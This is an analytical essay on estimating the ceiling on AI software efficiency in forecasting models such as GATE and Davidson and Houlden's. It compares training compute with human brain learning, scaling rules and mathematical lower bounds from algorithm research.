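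At fixed compute, the developer still uses 10^28 FLOP, and the result is an AI that baseline software could match only with 10^39 FLOP. The minimum compute for the original AI no longer matters, since the training run doesn't shrink. But nobody could check this equivalence by carrying out the 10^39 FLOP run. Under GATE's default limit on waste heat, the whole world can use 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, so the run would take all usable compute for five years. Interpreting such a ceiling therefore requires extrapolating the relationship between effective compute and capability far beyond any run that has taken place.

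The two limits would be equal if each software improvement were worth the same factor at every scale. They differ when gains are scale-dependent, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds many past gains in language-model training were. Suppose new software has an advantage of 6 OOMs in a run of 10^28 FLOP, and loses half an OOM of it for each OOM by which the run shrinks. In a run of 10^24 FLOP, four OOMs smaller, the advantage is 4 OOMs, so the run matches one of 10^28 FLOP with the old software. The same improvement is therefore worth 6 OOMs at fixed compute and 4 at fixed capability.

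GATE combines the two readings. Epoch takes its rate of software progress from studies of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score has fallen, but the simulation's planner uses the gains for ever larger effective training runs. The ceiling in GATE should therefore be the limit at the scale of those runs, and a ceiling estimated from how little compute a small, fixed task could require may be too low. Epoch acknowledges a related problem with using one number, S, for all software progress. S cannot distinguish improvements that reduce the compute needed for tasks AI can already do from those that let it do new tasks without saving much compute.

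### Years of progress

Davidson and Houlden also state their ceiling as 6 to 16 years of AI progress. A year of progress here means a tenfold increase in the effective compute used to train AI, which is roughly how much it has grown each year from chips and software combined. A ceiling of 11 OOMs is 11 years of progress. Davidson and colleagues break the yearly growth down into a factor of 4.2 from compute and 3 from algorithms, which multiply to 12.6, so the factor of ten is rounded. They also count in jumps of 3 OOMs, each about the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so 12 OOMs are four jumps.

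The unit is years of overall progress, which is easy to misread as years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has accounted for half of recent progress, so software alone has raised effective compute by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, a year. At that pace, software takes two years to produce one year of overall progress, and 22 years to produce 11.

Someone who took the 11 years to mean software progress alone would set the ceiling at 10^5.5, or about 320,000, instead of the correct 10^11. The full range would shrink from 6–16 OOMs to 3–8 OOMs. It would then look much like the upper half of GATE's range, but only because of the misreading.

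The simulation itself counts doublings of software. At the assumed pace of one doubling every three months,

1 year of progress = 2 years of software progress = 8 software doublings.

On these assumptions, a year of progress is eight doublings, so 11 years are 88 doublings and the range of 6 to 16 years is 48 to 128. Eight doublings are a factor of 256, although a year of progress is only a factor of ten in effective compute. Most of the difference arises because the simulation counts equally useful copies of an AI, and the paper treats one doubling of training efficiency as worth about two doublings of copies. Eleven OOMs are about 37 doublings of training efficiency, and therefore about 73 software doublings. The difference between 73 and 88 comes from rounded growth rates.

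The value of 44 for N, the number of doublings to the ceiling, is based on a footnote that counts only four doublings per year of progress. But the paper's results treat three years of progress as six years of software progress. On that basis, ten years of progress would be 20 years of software progress, or 80 doublings. The footnote implies that the ceiling is never more than 64 doublings away, which would make ten years of progress impossible at any speed. Yet the paper gives an 18% probability of ten years of progress within one year. Either the ceiling in the simulation is further away than the footnote says, or years of progress are counted differently in the results. Anyone who reruns the model should check the published code before choosing a value for N.

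The choice has a large effect when r, the returns to software research, is high. The next table shows the peak speed of software progress as a multiple of its speed just after automation, calculated using Davidson and Houlden's rule with p = 0.3.

| r at the start | Peak speed with 44 doublings | Peak speed with 88 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.5 | 9 times | 76 times |
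| 3.6 | 31 times | 880 times |

Doubling the distance to the ceiling roughly squares the peak speed, because r falls half as fast and progress accelerates through twice as many doublings. At the median r of 1.2, progress accelerates so little that the peak speed is close to 1 even when squared.

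## Estimating the ceiling from human learning

The highest published ceilings come from comparing the compute that AI needs for training with the computation a brain performs while a person learns. The brain is a working example of more efficient learning. Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI able to automate AI research will learn 2 to 6 OOMs less efficiently than a person, and that the best possible learning is 4 to 10 OOMs more efficient than a person's. Adding these gives their range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

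### The computation in thirty years of learning

The usual estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so growing up and becoming an expert takes about 10^24 FLOP. One H100 would perform about as many in thirty years. *GATE* credits the 10^24 figure to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the training compute for transformative AI from biological comparisons.

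The rate of 10^15 FLOP per second is an estimate of what a computer would need to do the same work as a brain, since brains don't perform FLOP. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) derives it by several methods. One starts from the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons, roughly 10^14 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the middle of that range on a log scale, 10 FLOP, gives 10^15 FLOP per second. Another method compares how fast brains and computers move information. It gives 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, and Carlsmith treats those results as very preliminary.

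In his Open Philanthropy summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, he says he consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP per second at less than 10%.

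Some estimates are much higher, but they are for copying the brain's machinery, most of which software can leave out if it only has to learn as well as a person. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10^18 FLOP a second for simulating the brain's network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for its detailed electrical behaviour and 10^25 for its metabolism.

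The next table shows how many OOMs less efficient AI training would be than human learning, for different brain estimates and amounts of training compute.

| Brain, FLOP a second | Thirty years of learning | AI trained on 10^28 FLOP | On 10^29 | On 10^36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | −2 | −1 | 6 |

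A negative number means that AI training would already be more efficient than human learning. If the AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 6 OOMs corresponds to estimates of the brain's compute between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which leaves out the upper part of Carlsmith's range. Because Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, a gap of at least 4 OOMs is more likely than not at that training compute.

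The comparison also assumes that the finished AI is as useful as a person for each FLOP it uses while working. Davidson and Houlden check this against their definition of full automation. A company running AI on 10^21 FLOP a second could run a million copies at the brain's rate. If it has 1,000 human researchers, a 900-fold increase in research labour takes the equivalent of 900,000 people, which is close to the million copies it could run.

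### A higher training requirement leaves more room

With the brain's total fixed at 10^24, the gap depends only on the training requirement, T:

gap to the brain in OOMs = log10 T − 24

With Davidson and Houlden's 10^28 FLOP the gap is 4 OOMs, and with the 10^29 in Forethought's note of March 2025 it is 5. *GATE* uses Davidson's 2023 median of 10^36 and gets 12. (That median is for 2020 algorithms. At the 0.4 OOMs a year that Epoch cites for software progress, about 2 of the 12 OOMs were already used up by GATE's starting date of 2025.)

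A modeller who raises the training requirement should therefore raise the ceiling too. If human-level AI would take 10^36 FLOP with current software, then current software learns a trillion times less efficiently than a person. If it would take 10^28 FLOP, current software is already much closer to the brain's efficiency and has less room to improve.

Let b be the room for improvement beyond the brain, in OOMs. The ceiling is then log10 T − 24 + b, and the physical compute needed to train human-level AI with the best possible software is

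T / S_max = 10^(24 − b) FLOP

The compute needed for the final training run does not depend on T. If the best software only matches the brain (b = 0), the run takes 10^24 FLOP, however much it would have taken at the start. About 390 H100s could perform that in a month. A higher T still delays human-level AI, because software has to improve more, but it does not change how much hardware the developer needs at the end.

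GATE lets users set T and S_max separately, and on this argument its defaults are inconsistent. The default T is 10^36.5 and the default ceiling is 10^4, so even perfect software would need 10^32.5 physical FLOP to train AI that can do every task. That is about 300 million times as much computation as a person's brain uses to learn. Even with the lowest T in the *GATE* paper's ranges, 10^33, and the highest ceiling, 10^8, training would take ten times as much computation as human learning.

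By contrast, GATE's assumptions about running AI allow it to become more efficient than the brain. An AI worker at the hardest tasks needs 10^24 effective FLOP a year, which at the default ceiling is 10^20 physical FLOP, while a brain uses about 3 × 10^22. So the default settings allow AI to become 300 times more efficient than the brain at working but keep it 300 million times less efficient at learning. Deep learning may really have this combination of strengths and weaknesses, but a user who doesn't believe that should raise the ceiling or lower T. Anyone who samples the two at random should make them positively correlated.

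### Seven ways to improve on the brain

For the second step, Davidson and Houlden list seven reasons why AI could learn more efficiently than a person and guess a range for each.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| A higher share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
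| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

The top three concern what the brain learns from. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, but if each second of life counts as one data point, a 30-year-old has seen only 10^9. Organisms don't live long enough to gather more, so Davidson and Houlden think the brain is probably too large for its experience. Much of that experience is also irrelevant. A machine-learning researcher spends at most eight hours a day on focused study, while an AI could study for 24, which gives the lower figure of 3. The relevant material could also be better, since people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who has prepared carefully. AI could produce even better material, including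 demonstrations of work beyond human ability.

The next three concern how the brain learns. Its signals travel slowly through three-dimensional space. It can't reuse the same weights in different parts of the network, as Transformers do. Each synapse adjusts itself using only local information, whereas a computer can work out how every weight contributed to an error. Davidson and Houlden also mention an advantage the brain has, which is that evolution developed its hardware and learning rules together, while AI software has to run on existing chips with limits on memory access.

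Human variation suggests that modest changes to the brain can bring large gains. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation used in lifetime learning would add about 30 IQ points. Combining the best mutations might add 100 points, equivalent to using about ten times the computation. This is a long linear extrapolation, because on a normal distribution only about one person in 76 billion would be 100 points above average.

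The range for better learning rules is based on the observation that evolution searches blindly and doesn't always find good designs. In giraffes, for instance, one nerve runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The human genome also limits the complexity of the brain's learning rules to about 10^9 bits, a limit that doesn't apply to software. Copies of an AI could also exchange their internal states directly, instead of having to coordinate through language as people do.

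Multiplying the seven low figures gives 10 × 3^6, or 7,290, which is just under 4 OOMs. Multiplying the high ones gives 9 × 10^13, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that some gains were counted under more than one heading, so they lowered the top of the range to 10 and left the bottom at 4.

### Multiplying guesses

Multiplying all the highest figures gives a total that could only be right if every gain turned out to be at its upper limit. The midpoints of the seven ranges add up to 8.9 OOMs. If the gains are independent and lognormally distributed, and each range covers the same share of the probability, the combined range for that share is about 6.5 to 11.4 OOMs. Assuming independence therefore lowers the top of the range from 14 and raises the bottom from 4.

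The errors may not be independent, since the same people guessed all the gains and could have been too optimistic or too cautious throughout. In that case, the full range from 4 to 14 better reflects the uncertainty.

Correcting for double counting lowers both ends of the range. A perfect curriculum would contain only relevant material, so the gain from better data probably includes the gain from more relevant data. Similarly, the mutations that make some people cleverer may work by improving learning rules or easing biological constraints. Treating the two data-quality factors as one with a range of 3 to 300, and the three brain-design factors as one with a range of 3 to 100, gives a total of 270 to 3 × 10^10, or 2.4 to 10.5 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden's top figure of 10 OOMs is close to the top of this range, but if double counting is the reason for lowering the top, the bottom should also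 fall by about one and a half OOMs.

The two steps also measure different kinds of gain, so adding them together could underestimate the ceiling. The gap to the brain is a reduction in compute at fixed capability, because a person reaches expert level with 10^24 FLOP and the AI needs 10^28. The gains beyond the brain are extra capability at fixed compute. If brain-like learning has a larger advantage in larger runs, its advantage in a run of 10^28 FLOP would be more than the 4 OOMs counted in the sum.

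### Whether the brain has too few data

The largest factor, accounting for up to 5 of the 14 OOMs, is training on more data relative to the size of the brain. The upper figure of 5 comes from a rule for training language models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that, to get the most from a given amount of compute, developers should scale the number of parameters (weights) and the amount of text in equal proportion. The best ratio is about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter.

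If a synapse counts as a parameter, the rule implies that the brain needs 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take about 63 million years to collect at one per second. The rule also implies that a much smaller network trained on much more data could perform as well as the brain. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden that such a network would need 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

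Taken literally, that result can't be right. Saving 4.5 OOMs would reduce 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^19. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so at 20 tokens per parameter this is enough to train a network with about 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. One H100 could do this training run in about nine hours. GPT-2 had three times as many parameters and was far below human ability.

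The Chinchilla rule describes how Transformers learn from text, and the brain evidently learns much more from each data point than they do. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay from June 2026, points out that the rule adds one error term for the number of parameters to another for the amount of data, so making a model larger does not reduce the error from having too little data. A Transformer limited to a person's experience would not catch up with a person by growing to 10^14 parameters. Since people do learn from that little data, either the rule's constants must be very different for brains or the rule must not apply to them.

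It is also unclear how to count the data. If a second of experience contained 100 data points instead of one, the shortfall would be 100 times smaller. One online commenter on an earlier discussion argued that successful networks, artificial and biological, tend to have a capacity that roughly matches the amount of data they take in, which would mean the brain is not short of data. *The sample efficiency black hole* gives a reason to doubt that sensory data matter so much. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words' worth of language tokens, yet their general intelligence is no lower.

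Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio for brains could be completely different, and their range starts at a factor of ten. They can still argue from biology that a short life limits experience. Humans may have evolved large brains because a large network makes the most of scarce data. If so, an AI developer with plenty of good data could save compute by using a smaller network, but we can't use the Chinchilla rule to work out how much.

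### What evolution and infancy contribute

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while an AI's training usually starts from random weights. If some of what people know comes from their genes, the 10^24 FLOP figure leaves out part of what it took to produce that knowledge. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one commenter argues that this gives people an advantage on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles used to compare how efficiently people and AI learn, because people already know how to see. The commenter also points out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while language models mostly learn from text that others wrote.

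Counting evolution's compute as part of human learning could reverse the comparison. GATE's highest training requirement, 10^41 FLOP, comes from Cotra's distribution, which includes evolution among its reference points. If human learning took anywhere near that much compute, an AI trained on 10^28 FLOP would already be about 13 OOMs more efficient.

There are two reasons not to count all of evolution's compute. First, the genome holds at most about 10^9 bits and the brain has 10^14 synapses, so genes can't set each connection separately. They must mostly specify the brain's layout and learning rules, which are the equivalent of an AI's design. Forecasters don't count the compute that developers spend searching for a design as part of the training run, so they shouldn't count evolution's search either. Second, developers can copy a good starting state as often as they like, so they would have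 to find it only once.

However, evolution weakens the link between the training requirement and the ceiling. A forecaster may set T at 10^41 because they think AI will have to repeat much of evolution's work. In that case, 10^24 is too low an estimate of the training requirement with the best software, and software gains can't cover all 17 OOMs between the two figures.

A commenter on an earlier estimate by Davidson raised a related doubt, arguing that better schooling wouldn't save much of the time people spend building a basic model of the world. He put that time at no less than a tenth of their first decade and said evolution has already heavily optimized at least the first couple of years. If two of the thirty years can't be shortened, better data can reduce the total by a factor of 15 at most, whereas the two data-quality factors in the table multiply to as much as 3,000. Davidson asked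 in reply whether the early years were beyond improvement and noted that the objection doesn't affect the argument about too little data. The limit of 15 also applies only to reaching human level with less compute, not to what better data could teach an AI that uses the full amount.

### Making better data and working together

Data good enough to take AI beyond human ability would have to come from AI itself, because no human could supply it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains that developers now improve their data by drawing on people, for example by paying experts to demonstrate tasks. Forethought expects that losing this source would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

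Making the data takes compute, which reduces the gain in efficiency. Suppose an AI writes 100 candidate passages for every one worth keeping. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so each useful token takes 206 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, or about 34 times as much. A 300-fold gain from better data would shrink to about ninefold. Developers could recover some of the loss by using the same data to train many models. Davidson and Houlden mention this compute as a limitation of their model, but they don't adjust their range of 3 to 300 for it.

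The case for including coordination on the list is weaker. Copies of an AI that share their internal states may work better together, but that doesn't reduce the compute needed to train any one of them. The gain belongs in the Forethought model's count of equally useful copies, but not in a ceiling on training efficiency or in a calculation of when a developer can meet a training requirement. Large training runs also get some of this gain already, by combining what many copies of a network learn from different batches of data.

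The table compares estimates of the room beyond the brain under these different treatments.

| Treatment | Low, OOMs | High, OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all seven factors | 3.9 | 14.0 |
| Davidson and Houlden's range | 4 | 10 |
| Treat the factors as independent | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| Merge overlapping factors | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| Merge them and leave out coordination | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Also leave out the shortage of data | 1.0 | 4.5 |

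The last row shows that the highest estimate falls by 5 OOMs if we drop the weakest calculation, which is the argument that the brain has too little data.

### How wide the range should be

When Davidson posted the paper online, several readers objected that its range was much too narrow. One asked why the gain from better learning rules should be 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, and why the gain from better data should stop at 300 times. Known physical limits hardly constrain either gain. The same reader also objected more broadly that a simulation with probability distributions makes guesses look like evidence.

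Davidson largely agreed about the range. He said he had interviewed people about how software could improve on the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He called the estimate for better learning rules especially ungrounded, because it covers every improvement that the other headings miss. He said he had probably underestimated the uncertainty, and that Lukas Finnveden had made a similar point. He suggested that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the figures substantially.

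He maintained that the paper contained some evidence. Readers can see roughly where its numbers come from for the shortage of data, the share of relevant data and human variation. The interviews also turned up several large gains beyond the brain, when they could have turned up none. After the exchange, Davidson and Houlden added a warning that removing biological constraints and improving learning rules could plausibly yield gains above their upper estimates.

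A commenter also pointed out an arithmetic error. The paper originally gave the product of the high figures as 12 OOMs, but it should have been 14. Davidson corrected the figure but kept the top of the range at 10. The commenter didn't think 14 OOMs was especially extreme as a limit on what any technology could achieve, and noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005.

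Davidson replied that transistors had started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, so he looked for a case where technology could be compared with the brain. At 10^15 FLOP a second and 20 watts, a brain performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit, allows roughly 3 × 10^19. That is about 6 OOMs above the brain, and the gap is larger if computers can avoid erasing bits. The comparison makes a gain of several OOMs over biology look reasonable, but energy efficiency has little to do with learning efficiency, so it doesn't help in choosing between 6 OOMs and 14.

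Davidson also tried raising the top of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 OOMs to 16, which extends the full range to 22. He thought 16 was too high but a reasonable choice, and found that it made ten years of progress in one year noticeably more likely. The bottom of the range got much less attention in the exchange, although double counting, the cost of making data and doubts about the Chinchilla rule are reasons to lower it.

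## Estimating the ceiling from mathematical lower bounds

Estimates of how far software could improve on the brain are mostly guesses. For some computing tasks, mathematicians can do better by proving that any algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps, called a lower bound. Dividing the number of steps current software takes by the lower bound gives the largest gain that could still be possible.

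Comparison sorting is the standard example. The task is to put n items in order, and the only permitted operation is to compare two items and see which comes first. The items could start in any of n! orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and the algorithm has to tell these orders apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any algorithm therefore needs

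2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log2(n!)

Four items have 24 possible orders, and four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 of them, so sorting four items takes at least five comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 items, the minimum is 8,530. Comparing every item with every other takes 499,500 comparisons, so the ceiling measured from that method is about a 59-fold gain. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons, so the possible gain from there is only 5%.

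The ceiling depends on the size of the task. For sorting a million items, the gain over comparing every pair can reach a factor of about 27,000. The ceiling also depends on which operations the proof allows. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, an algorithm can count how often each value occurs and sort 1,000 items in about 4,000 steps without comparing any of them.

Most lower bounds are less precise than this one. They describe only how fast the number of steps must grow with input size, ignoring constant factors. For example, the number of steps needed to sort n items by comparison must grow at least in proportion to n log n. Computer scientists call an algorithm with the slowest possible growth asymptotically optimal, but another algorithm with the same growth could still be a hundred times faster.

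### GATE's image-recognition estimate

Epoch's *GATE* cites proofs as a reason for a ceiling on software efficiency gains, but these proofs don't show how high the ceiling is. They are also hardly needed to show that it exists, because training takes at least one operation, so nobody can cut the compute for a run of 10^28 FLOP by more than 28 orders of magnitude.

To get a more useful number, Epoch estimates the least compute that could train a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that networks learn to sort into 1,000 classes. The calculation has three steps:

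1. **Parameters.** Epoch uses a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, under which a smooth fit to n points in d dimensions takes at least n × d parameters. It sets n to the 1,000 classes and d to 40, an estimate of how many independent ways the images vary. That gives 40,000 parameters.
2. **Data.** An image of 500 × 500 pixels contains about 4,000 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Epoch assumes that better algorithms could make do with 400, so 1,000 classes give 400,000 data points.
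3. **Compute.** At 6 FLOP per parameter per data point, the total is

6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 10^11 FLOP

One H100 could do this in a ten-thousandth of a second. By comparison, training ViT-Huge/14, a Transformer that classifies 89% of ImageNet's test images correctly, took 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch concludes that better software could have trained it with around 10 OOMs less compute (10.6 before rounding).

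### Counting images instead of classes

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) define n as the number of training examples. The number of classes does not appear in their theorem. When they apply it to ImageNet, they set n to 14 million images. Epoch's version sets n to the number of classes, which amounts to training the network on one picture from each class.

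The standard ImageNet benchmark has about 1.28 million training images. Neither paper does the sum with that number, but it is easy to check by keeping Epoch's other assumptions:

6 × (1.28 × 10^6 × 40) × (1.28 × 10^6 × 400) ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP

Counting images raises both the parameters and the data points by a factor of 1,280, so the compute rises about 1.6 million-fold. This shrinks the gap to ViT-Huge/14 from 10.6 orders of magnitude to 4.4.

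The next table repeats the sum with other assumptions. The rows after the first are recalculations that appear in neither paper.

| Assumptions | Parameters | Data points | Training FLOP | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's: 1,000 classes | 4 × 10^4 | 4 × 10^5 | 10^11 | 10.6 |
| 1.28 million images, one parameter each | 1.3 × 10^6 | 5.1 × 10^8 | 3.9 × 10^15 | 6.0 |
| 1.28 million images, 40 parameters each | 5.1 × 10^7 | 5.1 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 4.4 |
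| The same, with all 4,000 patches per image | 5.1 × 10^7 | 5.1 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 3.4 |
| Bubeck and Sellke's figures for 14 million images | 10^10 to 10^11 | 5.6 × 10^9 | 3.4 × 10^20 to 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

The second row doesn't require a smooth fit, and without that requirement, fitting n examples generally takes only about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke find that a smooth fit needs more, but they assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of them stays close to its average almost everywhere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit.

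The last row has a much smaller gap because Bubeck and Sellke assume that the images vary in far more than 40 ways. They start from about 200,000 values per image and guess that the effective dimension is a couple of OOMs lower. They also mention the estimate of 40 that Epoch uses, but are unsure how accurate it is for their purpose.

The corrected gap of 4.4 OOMs is close to GATE's default ceiling of 4, but this is a coincidence, because equally defensible assumptions give anything from almost nothing to 6. The baselines also differ, since ViT-Huge/14 dates from about four years before GATE's starting point. If computer vision software improved over that period at the rate Epoch cites, 0.4 OOMs a year, it had already gained about 1.6 of the 4.4 OOMs by the start of 2025.

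### Why no row is a proven limit

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem describes a trade-off between the size of a network and its smoothness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a function with p parameters fits the training examples closely enough, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms,

L ≥ √(n × d / p)

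L can be as low as 1 with n × d parameters, but it must be at least about 6 with n parameters and d = 40. The smaller network can still fit the images, but its output changes more sharply when they change slightly, which makes it easier to fool. Bubeck and Sellke care about smoothness for this reason, but a network doesn't need to be smooth to reach 89% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The requirement that the function fit the data "closely enough" is also demanding. The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, and it applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level, which means they have memorized part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that developers could avoid the need for a large network by stopping training once the error falls to that level.

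They call their application to real data highly speculative. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, they derive a minimum of 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. They compare this with experiments in which networks became both accurate and robust at somewhere between 2 × 10^5 and 3 × 10^6 parameters. The estimate matches fairly well for a rough guide, but some of the observed range is below the supposed minimum.

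The step from parameters to compute is unproven. Ordinary training uses six FLOP per parameter per data point when every data point passes through the whole network once. Software that used only part of the network for each data point would need less, and software that went through the data many times would need more. Even a correct lower bound on compute would only show that the ceiling can't be higher than a certain level. To show that software can reach that level, someone has to find an algorithm that does, as computer scientists did for sorting with merge sort.

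The theorem is even less useful for language models. The Chinchilla ratio is one parameter for every 20 tokens, while fitting every training token would take at least one parameter per token, and fitting them smoothly would take d parameters per token. Language models work with far fewer because they have to predict new text, not reproduce their training text, and the theorem sets a minimum only for fitting the training text.

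Nobody has defined the task of general intelligence precisely enough to prove anything about it. A proven limit for ImageNet would not be a substitute, because ceilings can be higher for larger tasks, as they are for sorting.

### How often algorithms reach their limits

If most algorithms were already close to their lower bounds, that might still be reason to expect a low ceiling for AI. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, provide the history needed to check whether they are. They chose problems from 57 textbooks in 11 fields and traced their solutions through more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, and counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly.

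Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family improved faster for larger inputs, by 6% a year for inputs of 1,000 items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. Progress has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time. Sherry and Thompson suggest three possible reasons but don't test them: some algorithms may have become optimal, the easy discoveries may have run out, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

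Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, tests the first one by collecting the best proven lower bounds for the same 113 families. She finds that 64% are already asymptotically optimal. In another 15%, the remaining gap grows more slowly than the input.

One of the optimal families is the maximum subarray problem, which means finding the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. The method from 1977 took a number of steps proportional to n^3. By 1982, researchers had reduced this to n. For a million numbers, that is a gain of about 12 OOMs in five years. Progress then stopped, because every algorithm has to read all n numbers. There was no long slowdown of the kind that GATE's equation produces.

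The 64% is less informative about AI than it looks because it includes 22 families whose best known algorithms take exponential time, meaning the number of steps multiplies with each item added to the input. For most of these, the lower bound depends on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven. The conjecture would rule out algorithms whose steps grow only as a fixed power of n, but much faster exponential algorithms could still exist. For 100 items, an algorithm that takes 1.1^n steps is 26 OOMs faster than one that takes 2^n. Without these 22 families, the optimal share falls to about 44%.

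Textbook problems are also an unrepresentative sample. Liu notes that researchers have probably studied them more thoroughly than other problems, and have worked on many of them for half a century. Software for training AI is still improving quickly, so it doesn't belong with the families that have stopped improving, and a 64% chance that it has no room left would be too high.

A gap between the best algorithm and the best lower bound doesn't prove that there is room for improvement either. By 1968, researchers had an algorithm for sequence alignment, which measures how many edits it takes to turn one string into another. Others showed that it was essentially optimal only in 2015, again by relying on a conjecture. For many families, the only known bound is the trivial one that an algorithm has to read its input.

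Matrix multiplication is one of these, and it accounts for most of the computation in training a neural network. The standard method takes 10^12 multiplications for two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, while each matrix has only 10^8 entries to read. The trivial bound therefore leaves room for a saving of about 4 OOMs. Some methods need a number of operations that grows more slowly with matrix size, but Sherry and Thompson report that, as far as they know, the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm and its successors have never run on a real computer, because their constant factors are so large.

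Memory limits may also keep developers from using the algorithm with the fewest steps. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, find that no single algorithm is best in both time and memory for 17% of 118 families. A ceiling that counts only arithmetic could therefore be higher than real chips can achieve.

### When an approximate answer is enough

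All three surveys leave out approximate algorithms. Rome and colleagues also exclude what they call inexact problems, such as generating an image that looks like a given texture, because people have no agreed way to tell whether an answer is correct. Much of the work forecasters expect AI to do is like this. An essay or a business plan can be good without being provably the best, and ViT-Huge/14 is useful even though it gets 11% of the images wrong.

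Accepting an approximate answer can greatly reduce the computation a task needs. Sherry and Thompson mention the problem of building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking up data. For n items, the best exact algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n log n, while approximate ones take a number proportional to n. With a million items, the approximate algorithms would take roughly 20 times fewer steps if the constant factors are similar.

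The usual lower bounds also concern the worst case, and the problems people need to solve are often easier. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) nevertheless found that SAT programs had improved by 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Her data came from three competitions between 2007 and 2011, which timed programs on 3,015 problems.

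Grace found even faster progress in mixed integer programming, an optimization problem that is also hard in the worst case. On modern hardware, some algorithms for it had roughly doubled in speed with each year of development, a gain of one OOM every 3.3 years. She warns that people singled out this problem because of its rapid progress. The SAT competitions are better evidence because the organizers planned them before anyone knew the results.

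Her other domains were games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations and machine learning. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and roughly half of that gain came from better hardware. Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Across the six domains, software contributed 50–100% as much as hardware did. Chess and Go programs could keep improving for decades because they only had to play better than their predecessors, not solve the game.

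None of this shows how far away the limits were. Grace points out that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by another. Machine learning seemed to be slowing sharply when she measured it by percentage accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. AI Impacts, which hosts a summary of her findings, noted in 2017 that machine learning had progressed faster since she wrote.

The trivial lower bound, that an algorithm must at least read its input, might carry over to AI. Suppose an AI has to take in as many data points as a person does in thirty years, or about 10^9. Reading them takes at least 10^9 operations. If training currently takes 10^28 FLOP, software gains at fixed capability can't exceed 19 OOMs, which is above the top of Davidson and Houlden's main range of 6 to 16. Even this limit holds only if the AI has to learn from data. Proven lower bounds therefore can't help a modeller choose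 between a ceiling of 4 OOMs and one of 16.

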